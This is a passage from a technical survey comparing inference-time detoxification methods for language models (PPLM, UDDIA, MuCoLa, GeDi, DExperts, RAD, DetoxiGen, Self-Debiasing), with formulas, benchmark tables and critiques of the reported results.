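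That classifier is a single layer with about a thousand weights per attribute, but it is still a learned auxiliary module, trained on Jigsaw's collection of labelled comments. It works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so Liu and colleagues had to train a new one for GPT-2 Large.

PPLM uses no prompt template. It also has no optimality guarantee, since there is no proof that its output follows p(x|a). Its update was inspired by Langevin sampling, which combines gradient steps with random noise and, in one variant, a test for accepting each step, but PPLM omits both the noise and the test.

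### Why the gradients are expensive

Ordinary generation only runs the model forward. PPLM adjusts vectors in every layer using a classifier on top of the network, so each gradient must pass back through the whole model. Every new token changes the text and hence the gradient, so PPLM can't reuse an earlier correction. At ten updates per token, a 20-token continuation takes 200 backward passes. Liu and colleagues measured 25 seconds per continuation, compared with about a tenth of a second for plain GPT-2 Large.

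Backpropagation also takes extra memory, because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which ordinary generation discards. PPLM still needs less memory than training does, because it computes no gradients for the weights. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.59 GiB for PPLM, about a quarter more than the 4.46 GiB for plain GPT-2 Large.

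That figure is for one short text at a time. The extra memory grows with the length of the text and the number of texts processed together, which limits batching, the usual way to make generation efficient. Several continuations of one prompt can normally share the prompt's stored history, but PPLM shifts the history differently for each continuation, so each needs its own copy.

### The original result and the reruns

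The original detoxification experiment used ten adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that an automatic search had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled the output. PPLM reduced the number of toxic passages from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). On three ordinary prompts, each a single word for an ethnic or religious group, the number fell from 15 of 150 to 10, and the change was not statistically significant for any single prompt.

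PPLM's impressive result on adversarial triggers may be weak evidence that it counters toxicity specifically. A trigger found by automatic search depends on the model's exact computations, so almost any disturbance might break it. The experiment did not compare PPLM with a random shift of the same size.

Three later papers reran PPLM on RealToxicityPrompts. One of them, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), used a 1.4-billion-parameter model built at DeepMind.

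| Rerun | Base model | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts | Toxic rate, toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 | 48% → 17% | 88% → 49% |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 44% → 25% | 87% → 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 52.0% → 51.8% | – |

The first row overstates PPLM's advantage because Gehman and colleagues, to save time, sampled only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, compared with 25 for the unmodified model. With 10 continuations, plain GPT-2 would have had a toxic rate between 23% and 48% on the non-toxic prompts, depending on how unevenly toxicity is spread over them. On the toxic prompts, its rate would have been at least 57%. PPLM still has lower rates, but perhaps by only a few percentage points.

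Liu and colleagues found that PPLM had almost no effect on toxicity but raised perplexity from 25.45 to 32.58. They chose its settings using only 20 prompts, so a better search might have helped. But Yang and colleagues also found little effect on a new set of prompts that mention gender, where PPLM's toxic rate was 70.9% and the base model's was 71.4%. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), PPLM also did worse than DAPT.

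The rerun at DeepMind is the most informative, partly because Dathathri co-wrote it, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain a weak result. It included a very simple filter that samples up to four continuations, stops at the first one a toxicity classifier scores below 0.01, and otherwise keeps the lowest-scoring one. This reduced the toxic rate to 5% on non-toxic prompts and 31% on toxic ones, far below PPLM's 25% and 76%. Adding PPLM to the filter lowered the rates further, to 3% and 23%. The filter used a stronger classifier than PPLM's single layer, which probably accounts for part of the gap, but drawing four samples takes much less compute than 200 backward passes.

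The original paper's sentiment experiments gave an early hint of this. Picking the best of several unmodified samples produced the intended sentiment 41.5% of the time, compared with 39.6% for gradient steering, which also had clearly worse fluency. Steering did much better than sampling on topics (46.9% to 15.8%), because the unmodified model seldom wrote about the requested topic. Detoxification is more like the sentiment task, since most continuations are already civil.

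### UDDIA: adjusting fewer numbers

UDDIA, by Yang and colleagues, keeps PPLM's classifier and objective but adjusts different values. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, called the bias. During generation, UDDIA tunes only the biases in the upper layers, so the gradient travels back through only part of the network.

UDDIA starts by tuning the upper half of the model's layers. If the finished text has perplexity above a set threshold, the program rejects it and generates the whole text again, tuning fewer layers. If no attempt passes, it keeps the most fluent one. UDDIA changes some of the model's weights only during generation and needs no training run beforehand.

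UDDIA lowered the toxic rate on GPT-2 Large to between 17% and 19%, at roughly twice PPLM's speed, so PPLM's classifier can't fully explain its failure on the same model. With the stricter threshold, UDDIA's perplexity was 22.64, lower than the base model's 25.45. The paper suggests that the classifier's gradient leads to more natural text, but a simpler explanation is that the program discards texts with high perplexity. Without that step, UDDIA's perplexity was much higher.

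Human raters rated the toxicity of UDDIA's text at 1.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.66 for GPT-2's, and found it nearly as fluent as GPT-2's. Batching is still awkward because the biases are part of the model, so each text in a batch would need its own set.

### MuCoLa: sampling the whole continuation

PPLM and UDDIA both work from left to right, and their classifier sees no further than the next token. A sentence can be harmless until its last word. MuCoLa, from Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, revises the entire continuation at once. It begins with random tokens and repeatedly updates their embeddings e:

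e ← Proj( e − η ∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z )

Here η is the step size, z is random noise, and β sets the amount of noise, which shrinks over time. "Proj" replaces each result with the embedding of the nearest real token. Without this projection, most of the solutions were garbled. The energy E is low for good texts:

E = −log P(y|x) + λ · (f(y) − ε)

P(y|x) is the base model's probability for continuation y after prompt x, f(y) is the classifier's estimate that y is toxic, and ε is the highest acceptable value of f(y), set to 0.01 in these experiments. The multiplier λ grows as long as f(y) exceeds ε, so toxicity is penalized more and more heavily. Once f(y) is within the limit, λ falls towards zero and only the base model's probability counts. PPLM, in contrast, keeps steering the text away from toxicity even when it is already clean.

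| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| UDDIA, looser threshold | 0.332 | 17.2% | 26.92 |
| UDDIA, stricter threshold | 0.341 | 18.9% | 22.64 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.92 |

The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues reused both and Kumar and colleagues reused the first, although Perspective had been changing. The 2023 rescoring put UDDIA's average maximum well below MuCoLa's, so the order of the two is uncertain. The improvement over PPLM is probably too large to be explained by changes in Perspective. MuCoLa's remaining 8.8% also reflects the limits of its constraint, because a text that satisfies MuCoLa's own classifier can still score as toxic on Perspective.

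The convergence theory for Langevin sampling applies to long runs with small steps. MuCoLa runs for at most 250 iterations and rounds to real tokens after each iteration, so its samples are approximate. The user must fix the length of the continuation in advance, and at 50 tokens many outputs ended in repetition. The classifier must share the base model's embeddings, which again ties it to one model. Kumar and colleagues report that generation is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary decoding.

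### Gradients in work from 2025 and 2026

Later work has adopted PPLM's broader idea of changing a frozen model's behaviour through its hidden states more than its method of backpropagating for every token. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) cites PPLM as earlier work, alongside newer methods that add a prepared "steering vector" to the hidden states. *FineSteer* (2026) describes the standard way to do this, which is to average the differences between activations over a set of examples and add the result during generation, with little computation beyond the addition itself.

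Such vectors need little compute but are unreliable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a separate model to predict, early in a text, whether the steering will work, and reaches an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of only about 0.7.

Gradients still help to build some of these vectors. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to find the tokens that most influence whether a model prefers a good answer to a bad one, and derives steering vectors from those tokens. The vectors raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark by 13.22%.

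*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps MuCoLa's aim of judging the whole continuation but doesn't use gradients. It trains a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of word sequences, to imitate the language model's possible continuations. The hidden Markov model is simple enough to sum over all of them exactly, so the method can estimate how each candidate token affects the chance of a non-toxic continuation. Average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, and decoding took 14% longer. TIDE (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) still follows a gradient during generation but estimates it using only forward passes.

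Per-token backpropagation remains useful for testing a new differentiable score on small models when speed matters little. It is hard to justify for detoxification in a working product, given how well drawing four samples and filtering them performed in comparison.

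## GeDi, DExperts and RAD: guidance from separately trained models

GeDi, DExperts and RAD avoid PPLM's slow gradient calculations by using a second model to score possible next tokens directly. They combine these scores with the base model's logits and then sample as usual. None of the three methods changes the base model's weights or uses a prompt template, but they all need a learned auxiliary module, and most of their strengths and weaknesses come from how it is trained.

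### GeDi

*GeDi* (Krause et al., 2020), short for "generative discriminator", uses a class-conditional language model as its auxiliary module. This model predicts the next token of a text given a label for that text. For detoxification, it is a version of GPT-2 Medium trained on comments, each preceded by a code that marks it as toxic or civil. The model then gives different next-token probabilities for the same text under the two codes.

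Bayes' rule turns this difference into a classification. Let p₊(v) and p₋(v) be the probabilities of token v under the civil and toxic codes, and let π₊ and π₋ be the current estimates that the text so far is civil or toxic. Then

p(civil | text + v) = π₊ p₊(v) / (π₊ p₊(v) + π₋ p₋(v))

and the program samples the next token from

p_final(v) ∝ p(v) · p(civil | text + v)^ω

where p(v) is the base model's probability and ω sets the strength of the steering. (The full version also adjusts for the length of the text.)

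To score every possible next token, an ordinary classifier would have to process the text again with each of the 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary added to the end. GeDi's module needs only two passes, one under each code, because a language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once. Krause and colleagues trained it both to predict the next token and to classify the text, since good next-token predictions don't guarantee accurate classification.

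If the text so far looks clearly civil, π₋ is close to zero and the classification probability stays near 1 for almost any next token, including a mildly offensive one. Steering is then weak unless ω is large, which may be why the recommended value is 30. An exponent this large also magnifies small classification errors. An error that lowers the estimate for a token from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces that token's weight by about 70%.

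*GeDi* reports that the method made GPT-2 XL significantly less toxic without harming its linguistic quality and generated text more than 30 times faster than PPLM. When Liu and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Large, the toxic rate fell from 52.0% to 21.7%, but perplexity rose from 25.45 to 60.03, the highest in their comparison. The recommended settings penalize repeated words, which probably explains part of the increase, since repetition lowers perplexity.

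### DExperts

DExperts skips the classification and uses the two sets of predictions directly. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2 on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the "expert" from 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. At each step, both models read the same text as the base model. If their logits are z⁻ and z⁺ and the base model's are z, the program samples from

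softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

DExperts multiplies each token's original probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, then rescales the results to sum to one. With α = 2, the setting in the main experiment, a token three times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its original probability multiplied by nine before rescaling.

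DExperts applies nucleus sampling to the base model's probabilities before adding the experts' correction, so the correction can only adjust the scores of tokens that are already plausible under the base model. This keeps odd words out of the text, but if the base model assigns nearly all its probability to an offensive word, there may be no alternative left to promote.

The main experiment used the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that later became the standard test, and it included versions with one of the two models missing:

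| Guidance for GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| Expert writing on its own | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| Both, built on GPT-2 Large | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| Both, built on GPT-2 Small | 11.8% | 38.20 |

The expert is hardly less toxic than the unmodified model, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on non-toxic comments failed to detoxify a larger model. The expert is useful because of the subtraction z⁺ − z⁻. Both it and the anti-expert have learned the style of online comments, so most of that style cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between civil and toxic comments. When the base model replaces the expert, the subtraction also penalises the ordinary vocabulary of online comments, which probably explains the much higher perplexity.

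Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the automatic scores suggest. Three crowd workers rated each of 240 comparisons between DExperts and plain GPT-2. They picked DExperts as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2, and the two were equally fluent. As with Quark, the improvement looks smaller partly because most continuations are harmless to begin with.

DExperts also reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level with only about 650 comments and three minutes of training on one GPU. An organisation with its own definition of unacceptable language could therefore train a custom anti-expert quickly and with little data. Someone could also use the method to generate abusive text, because a negative α reverses the steering.

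### RAD

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the two language models with a single reward model. They took GPT-2 Small, swapped its output layer for one that returns a score between 0 and 1, and trained it on two million Jigsaw comments. Each comment's label was a continuous toxicity value instead of a yes or no. During generation, the program takes the k tokens with the highest logits, appends each one to the text and has the reward model score the results. It then samples from

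softmax( z + βρ )

where z holds the logits of those k tokens, ρ their rewards (high for civil text) and β the strength of the steering. To detoxify GPT-2 Large, Deng and Raffel used k = 20 or 50 and values of β from 10 to 300.

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is a" and only three tokens are in play. The figures are invented:

| | "moron" | "teacher" | "baker" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
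| Base probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Expert's logit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DExperts' logit, α = 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| DExperts' probability | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Reward | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| RAD's probability, β = 10 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| RAD's probability, β = 100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

For DExperts, the new logit of "moron" is 2 + 2 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1. For RAD with β = 10, the three logits become 8, 10 and 9.5. Both methods make the insult unlikely. At β = 100, however, RAD nearly always picks "baker" over "teacher" because the rewards of these two harmless words differ by 0.05. Strong steering therefore also amplifies reward differences unrelated to toxicity, which makes the text less natural and less varied.

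#### Reusing earlier computation

Scoring 20 candidates at every step would be very slow if the reward model had to reprocess the whole text each time. A bidirectional model such as BERT, which many classifiers use, has to do this because each token's hidden states depend on the tokens after it as well as those before, so adding one token changes all of them.

GPT-2 is unidirectional, so each token draws information only from earlier tokens. The stored keys and values for the existing text therefore stay valid, and the reward model only has to process the new candidates. After sampling a token, the program keeps that candidate's keys and values and drops the others. Excluding the prompt, a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step requires the reward model to process 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 if it reread the continuation for every candidate. In general, with k candidates per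 step and a continuation of m tokens, the number of tokens processed grows with km instead of km².

#### Results on GPT-2

Deng and Raffel used the same prompts as Liu and colleagues. They rescored most of the older methods' output in May and June 2023 because the Perspective API, which measures toxicity, had changed.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate, 2021 scores | Toxic rate, 2023 scores | Average maximum toxicity, 2023 scores |
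| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 52.0% | 25.7% | 0.384 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.5% | 0.242 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 2.1% | 0.201 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | – | 2.6% | 0.211 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | – | 0.5% | 0.148 |

The rescoring halved plain GPT-2's toxic rate and cut DExperts' rate to a sixth, but it didn't change how the methods ranked. RAD needs a fairly high β to beat DExperts on toxicity.

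The paper's claim that RAD matches retraining is harder to assess because it compares new scores with 2022 scores for PPO and Quark. Deng and Raffel kept the old scores, reasoning that both models had been trained against the older version of Perspective and would have turned out differently with the new one. That would justify retraining the models, but it doesn't make the two sets of scores comparable. Rescoring would probably have lowered the 2022 scores.

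The fluency comparison has a similar problem. RAD's perplexity is 13.7 at k = 20 and β = 100, against 32.41 for DExperts, but the figures for DExperts and GeDi are identical to those in Liu and colleagues' paper, where plain GPT-2 Large scored 25.45. In the RAD paper, plain GPT-2 Large scores 11.31, so the two sets of figures must have been measured differently. DAPT's perplexity in the Quark comparison has the same problem. Relative to its own baseline, RAD increases perplexity by 21% and DExperts by 27%. Even that comparison is rough, because RAD's perplexity depends heavily on how many candidates it considers. At β = 10, going from 20 candidates to 50 raised perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86 and barely changed toxicity.

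### Scoring unfinished text

People usually train reward models to judge complete texts, but guiding generation requires scoring partial ones. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained in the standard way, on pairs of complete texts of which people preferred one, can give a partial text any score without affecting its performance in training. In their extreme example, the reward is zero for every partial text and takes its real value only at the last token. This model would provide no guidance until the end, too late to prevent an insult earlier in the sentence.

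The theorem applies directly to ARGS, a 2024 method that guides generation with exactly this kind of reward model. Rashid and colleagues sometimes describe RAD as having the same flaw, but RAD's training covers beginnings explicitly. For a comment of l tokens with label r̂, the loss is

L = Σₜ t · (rₜ − r̂)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where rₜ is the model's prediction after t tokens. Every beginning receives the label of the whole comment, and mistakes cost more as the comment nears its end. In a four-token comment, the four predictions have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

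Many comments share a beginning but have different labels. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, show that the loss is then lowest when the prediction is a weighted average of those labels. RAD's score for a beginning therefore estimates how the text will turn out, which is what guidance requires. However, shorter comments get more weight. If a two-token beginning occurs in a four-token comment with label 1 and in a nine-token comment with label 0, the weights are 2/10 and 2/45, and the best prediction is 0.82 instead of 0.5. This probably causes little bias overall in Liu and colleagues' version of the Jigsaw data, where toxic and non-toxic comments both average about 65 tokens.

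A bigger limitation is that the average describes how Jigsaw's commenters finished their sentences, which may differ from how the base model would finish them. If commenters usually follow a certain phrase with abuse and the base model seldom does, RAD will steer away from a harmless phrase. CriticControl, from *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), avoids this by training a "critic" to predict the reward that the base model's own continuation will earn. The rewards come from a BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, and the critic learned from continuations of 90,000 prompts.

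Rashid and colleagues instead keep the standard training on preference pairs but shorten the texts, treating the beginning of the preferred text as preferred too. In their experiments this worked better than ARGS. They also proved that the resulting token-by-token procedure doesn't correspond to any single optimal model of the kind PPO aims for. This leaves open whether RAD's formula is optimal in some narrower sense. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring the beginning of a text by its best possible completion. That makes sense for finding one excellent answer, but it could be too lenient for detoxification, because a beginning that usually leads to abuse would still score well if some civil ending exists.

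### The vocabulary problem

GeDi and DExperts combine predictions token by token, so their modules must have the same vocabulary as the base model. Otherwise, the methods would add the score for one word fragment to the logit of another. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada with models built on GPT-2 because the two families share a vocabulary. Ada's toxic rate fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same as the result on GPT-2 Large. The same experts would not work on LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of models, because it splits text differently. Deng and Raffel estimate that GeDi and DExperts would add only 1% to 2% to the computation of LLaMA 65B, but their estimate assumes GPT-2 modules, which could not be attached without a way to translate between the vocabularies.

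RAD is more flexible because its reward model returns one score for a piece of text, so the program can convert LLaMA's candidate to plain text, retokenize it for GPT-2 and score it. Deng and Raffel used their GPT-2 Small reward model to guide four sizes of LLaMA, and it worked less well than on GPT-2. At β = 100 and k = 20, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.384 to 0.148 for GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.338 to 0.221 for LLaMA 7B. Reducing LLaMA 7B's toxicity to 0.125 required β = 500, which raised perplexity from 12.93 to 29.97 and lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.81 to 0.69.

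Deng and Raffel suggest that the different tokenizers are the cause. LLaMA may split a word into two tokens where GPT-2 has one. When LLaMA has generated only the first token, the reward model receives a fragment that was rare in its training data, and its score may be distorted. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. LLaMA is also a stronger model with more confident predictions, and adding a given amount to a token's logit changes little when another token's logit is much higher. Results within the LLaMA family, where all sizes have the same tokenizer, are weak evidence of such an effect. At β = 100, average maximum toxicity was 0.221 for the 7B model and 0.232 for the 65B model, although they started at almost the same level.

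The paper recommends using a small model from the base model's own family. Troshin and colleagues did this, guiding Llama 2 with a reward model built on TinyLlama, which has the same tokenizer. The guidance worked, but they didn't compare it with a reward model that used a different tokenizer, so the size of the tokenizer's effect is still unknown.

### Smaller modules

DExperts built on GPT-2 Large loads three large models instead of one, and RAD calls its reward model once for every candidate. Several later methods are designed to provide the same guidance with less memory or computation.

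#### One reward call per token

Troshin and colleagues changed RAD's reward model so that it scores all candidates in one pass, as a language model does. It reads the text so far, produces a hidden state h, and computes the reward of each candidate v from that candidate's embedding e(v):

r(v) = h · w + h · W e(v)

Here w and W are learned. The first term is the same for every candidate, so only the second affects the probabilities. During training, the researchers push the second term towards zero for randomly chosen tokens. This teaches the guidance model not to adjust the base model's score for a token when the training data provides no evidence about it.

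This design is less expressive than RAD's. It could fail, for example, on a long list of permitted and forbidden full names, where each last name's score depends on exactly which first name precedes it. The Jigsaw data doesn't seem to require that much flexibility. When Troshin and colleagues trained the faster model to imitate RAD's scores, its trade-off between toxicity and fluency closely followed RAD's, whether they measured toxicity with Perspective or with an open classifier. However, the faster model scores tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so unlike RAD, it can't guide a model that uses a different vocabulary.

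#### DetoxiGen: a toxic prompt instead of a toxic model

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, which uses the base model as its own anti-expert. The researchers trained 100 "virtual tokens", input embeddings that correspond to no words, on the 160,000 toxic Jigsaw comments. With these tokens before the prompt, the frozen model writes toxic text. For GPT-2 Large, they have 128,000 parameters, compared with the model's 774 million. Like Quark's special tokens, they count as a learned auxiliary module, not a prompt template.

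At each step, the base model runs with and without the virtual tokens, giving probabilities q and p. After nucleus sampling has removed the unlikely tokens, the program computes

p + α (p − q)

sets any negative values to zero and rescales. With the chosen setting, α = 5, this removes every token that is more than 1.2 times as likely with the toxic prompt as without it. DExperts, in contrast, only ever makes a token less likely.

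DetoxiGen reduced GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 40.0% to 11.5% on 1,000 validation prompts. Niu and colleagues also report that it beats DExperts on the standard prompts, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 against 0.314. This claim is doubtful because the DExperts figure is from 2021, and the 2023 rescoring had already lowered it to 0.201.

With DetoxiGen, GPT-2 XL had a toxic rate of 12.4% when the virtual tokens were trained on GPT-2 XL itself, but 23.0% when GPT-2 Small supplied the toxic predictions, although the two models share a vocabulary. DExperts worked as well with small experts as with large ones, probably because its expert and anti-expert are the same size, so subtracting one from the other cancels out whatever is peculiar to a small model. DetoxiGen subtracts the toxic predictions from those of the base model, so any difference between the two models ends up in the correction.

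#### Putting the module inside the base model

*Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Otter, a method for inserting the module into the base model. Otter lengthens the hidden states in every layer and adds attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The added components take the original hidden states as input, but blocks of zeros in the enlarged weight matrices prevent them from changing those states. One pass therefore produces both the base model's unchanged logits and a second output, which can be a reward or the logits of an expert.

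For detoxification, the researchers trained Otter to replace the experts in DExperts. They also tried a much simpler version, a single trainable layer on top of the frozen model's last hidden state.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.41 | 2.32 billion |
| Otter | 11.9% | 38.56 | 1.24 billion |
| Single added layer | 25.2% | 44.81 | 777 million |

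The DExperts row again repeats the 2021 scores, so the small difference from Otter means little. The comparison between Otter and the single layer is more reliable, and shows that the last hidden state alone doesn't provide enough information to imitate the experts well. The reward version gave a similar result in a test of helpful and harmless answers from Llama 7B, with an average reward of 3.98 without guidance, 4.22 with a single added layer, 4.92 with Otter and 5.03 with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Otter runs almost as fast as the base model. However, each Otter module works with only one base model, while a single RAD reward model can serve many.

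#### A simpler kind of model

Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a hidden Markov model in a further attempt to reduce the compute that guidance needs. It lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152, slightly below the 0.163 of TRACE, an earlier method based on the same idea. Two years before, RAD had lowered it from 0.384 to 0.148. The nearly identical starting points suggest that Perspective had changed little in between, and the newer method's toxicity scores on this test are no better than RAD's. Its output was somewhat more varied, with 0.85 of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 0.81 for RAD with 20 candidates and 0.84 with 50.

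## Self-Debiasing and other methods that rely on hand-written prompts

DExperts and DetoxiGen predict how a toxic text would continue and steer away from that continuation, but both need labelled comments to train the component that makes the prediction. Self-Debiasing gets a similar prediction by prompting the base model with one English sentence. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, reasoned that web text contains enough abuse for a model trained on it to imitate abuse when prompted, and that the imitation shows which words to avoid.

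### How Self-Debiasing works

At each step the base model reads the text so far, x, in two versions. One is x alone. The other starts with a template, "The following text contains", followed by a description such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". For every possible next token w, the program computes the difference

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | template + x)

which is negative if the template makes w more likely. It then samples from

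p̃(w) ∝ α(w) · p(w | x)

where α(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and α(w) = exp(λ Δ(w)) otherwise. The decay constant λ sets the strength. In the experiments α never went below 0.01, because a probability of zero for a word that does occur would make the perplexity infinite.

Here is the earlier prompt "My neighbour is a" again, with invented probabilities:

| | "moron" | "teacher" | "baker" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
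| Base probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with the template | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Δ | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| New probability, λ = 10 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| New probability, λ = 50 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Before rescaling, setting λ = 10 reduces the weight of "moron" to exp(−1.8), or about 17%, of its original value. The two harmless words keep their original ratio at any λ, whereas strong steering with RAD made "baker" far more likely than "teacher". To suppress several kinds of language at once, the program runs one template for each kind and uses the lowest Δ.

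Δ is a difference between probabilities, while DExperts uses their ratio. As a result, Self-Debiasing barely penalizes some tokens that the template makes more likely. If the template raises the probability of a slur from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold increase, Δ is only −0.009 and the slur loses just 9% of its weight at λ = 10. A token that already has a probability of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, so its weight also changes little. This may explain one of the published failures, in which GPT-2 XL continued a quoted death threat identically with and without Self-Debiasing.

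Self-Debiasing needs no retraining, gradients or auxiliary module. Schick and colleagues don't prove that it is optimal, but their formula has the same form as the exact solution given earlier for PPO, p₀ · exp(β r), applied to a single token. The reward r is Δ, set to zero when positive, and λ takes the place of β. A larger value of either means stronger steering. The method therefore solves the kind of problem for which other methods are marked "known" in the table. Whether that helps depends on how well Δ measures toxicity.

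### The original experiment

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on the 1,225 challenging prompts, using descriptions of six kinds of language at once, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. They generated one continuation per prompt with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling. Their results therefore give the share of continuations that contained such language, and the standard toxic rate over 25 samples per prompt would be higher.

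| GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | – |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 18.8 |

The mildest setting did about as well as banning words, and combining the two lowered the share to 36.5%. The comparison with DAPT is less informative because the DAPT model here was trained on only 10,000 documents, while Gehman and colleagues used about 150,000.

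Human raters confirmed the improvement on 100 of the prompts, judging 39.0% of the unmodified model's continuations toxic and 19.7% of those from Self-Debiasing at λ = 100. Perspective flagged far more of the text (69% and 31%), but the relative reduction was similar. The human-rated reduction is much larger than those for Quark and DExperts on non-toxic prompts. Raters also found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent (87.0% against 83.3%), although Self-Debiasing increased perplexity on Wikipedia text.

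The method depends on how well the model understands the description. To test this, Schick and colleagues asked models whether a given text contained each kind of language and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%. These figures measure agreement with labels from Perspective, some of which are wrong.

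### Asking for polite text directly

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for requesting toxic text and subtracting it instead of directly requesting non-toxic text. Language models of the time handled negation badly, the indirect method extends easily to several categories, and a direct request disturbs the text more. The paper supports the last reason with an argument about ordinary English, not an experiment. Someone who reads "The following text is not racist" expects the text to have something to do with race, since otherwise nobody would have needed to say so. A model trained on human writing may make the same inference and shift its predictions towards the topic.

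Lu and colleagues did test direct requests, as a comparison for UniDetox. Their short instruction asked for "respectful, neutral, and safe" text without harmful or biased content. The long one also listed things to avoid, such as racist, sexist, toxic and illegal content. These are the toxic rates on ToxiGen prompts, scored with Perspective:

| | No instruction | Short instruction | Long instruction |
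| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| OPT-6.7B | 68% | 52% | 60% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| Llama 2-7B | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Only OPT clearly improved. The long instruction did worse than the short one on GPT-2 XL and OPT, which fits the argument that naming a topic makes a model more likely to write about it, although the two instructions also differ in length and phrasing. The paper reports that variety fell sharply with both instructions. The drop was almost the same size in every model and was larger with the long instruction, so the calculation may have included the instruction itself.

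None of these four models was trained to follow instructions. A base model continues an instruction as if it were the opening of a document, so it may not comply. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama 2-7B-chat, which Meta had tuned for conversation. An instruction lowered the toxic rate from 39% to 32% on the main prompts, as scored by the open classifier Detoxify. On prompts about people with disabilities, the rate was 26% without an instruction, 27% with the short instruction and 26% with the long one.

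Instruction tuning thus seems to help only modestly in this case. Model size may also matter, since Ganguli and others had earlier found that only models with more than 22 billion parameters could avoid harmful output through positive instructions alone. Llama 2-7B-chat is well below that size and dates from 2023, so its result is a poor guide to how today's largest assistants respond when asked to be civil.

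### Toxification Reversal

Self-Debiasing changes the probabilities at the very end of the model's computation. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, use the same kind of template to change the hidden computation that leads to them. They write two prefixes:

- Negative: "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:"
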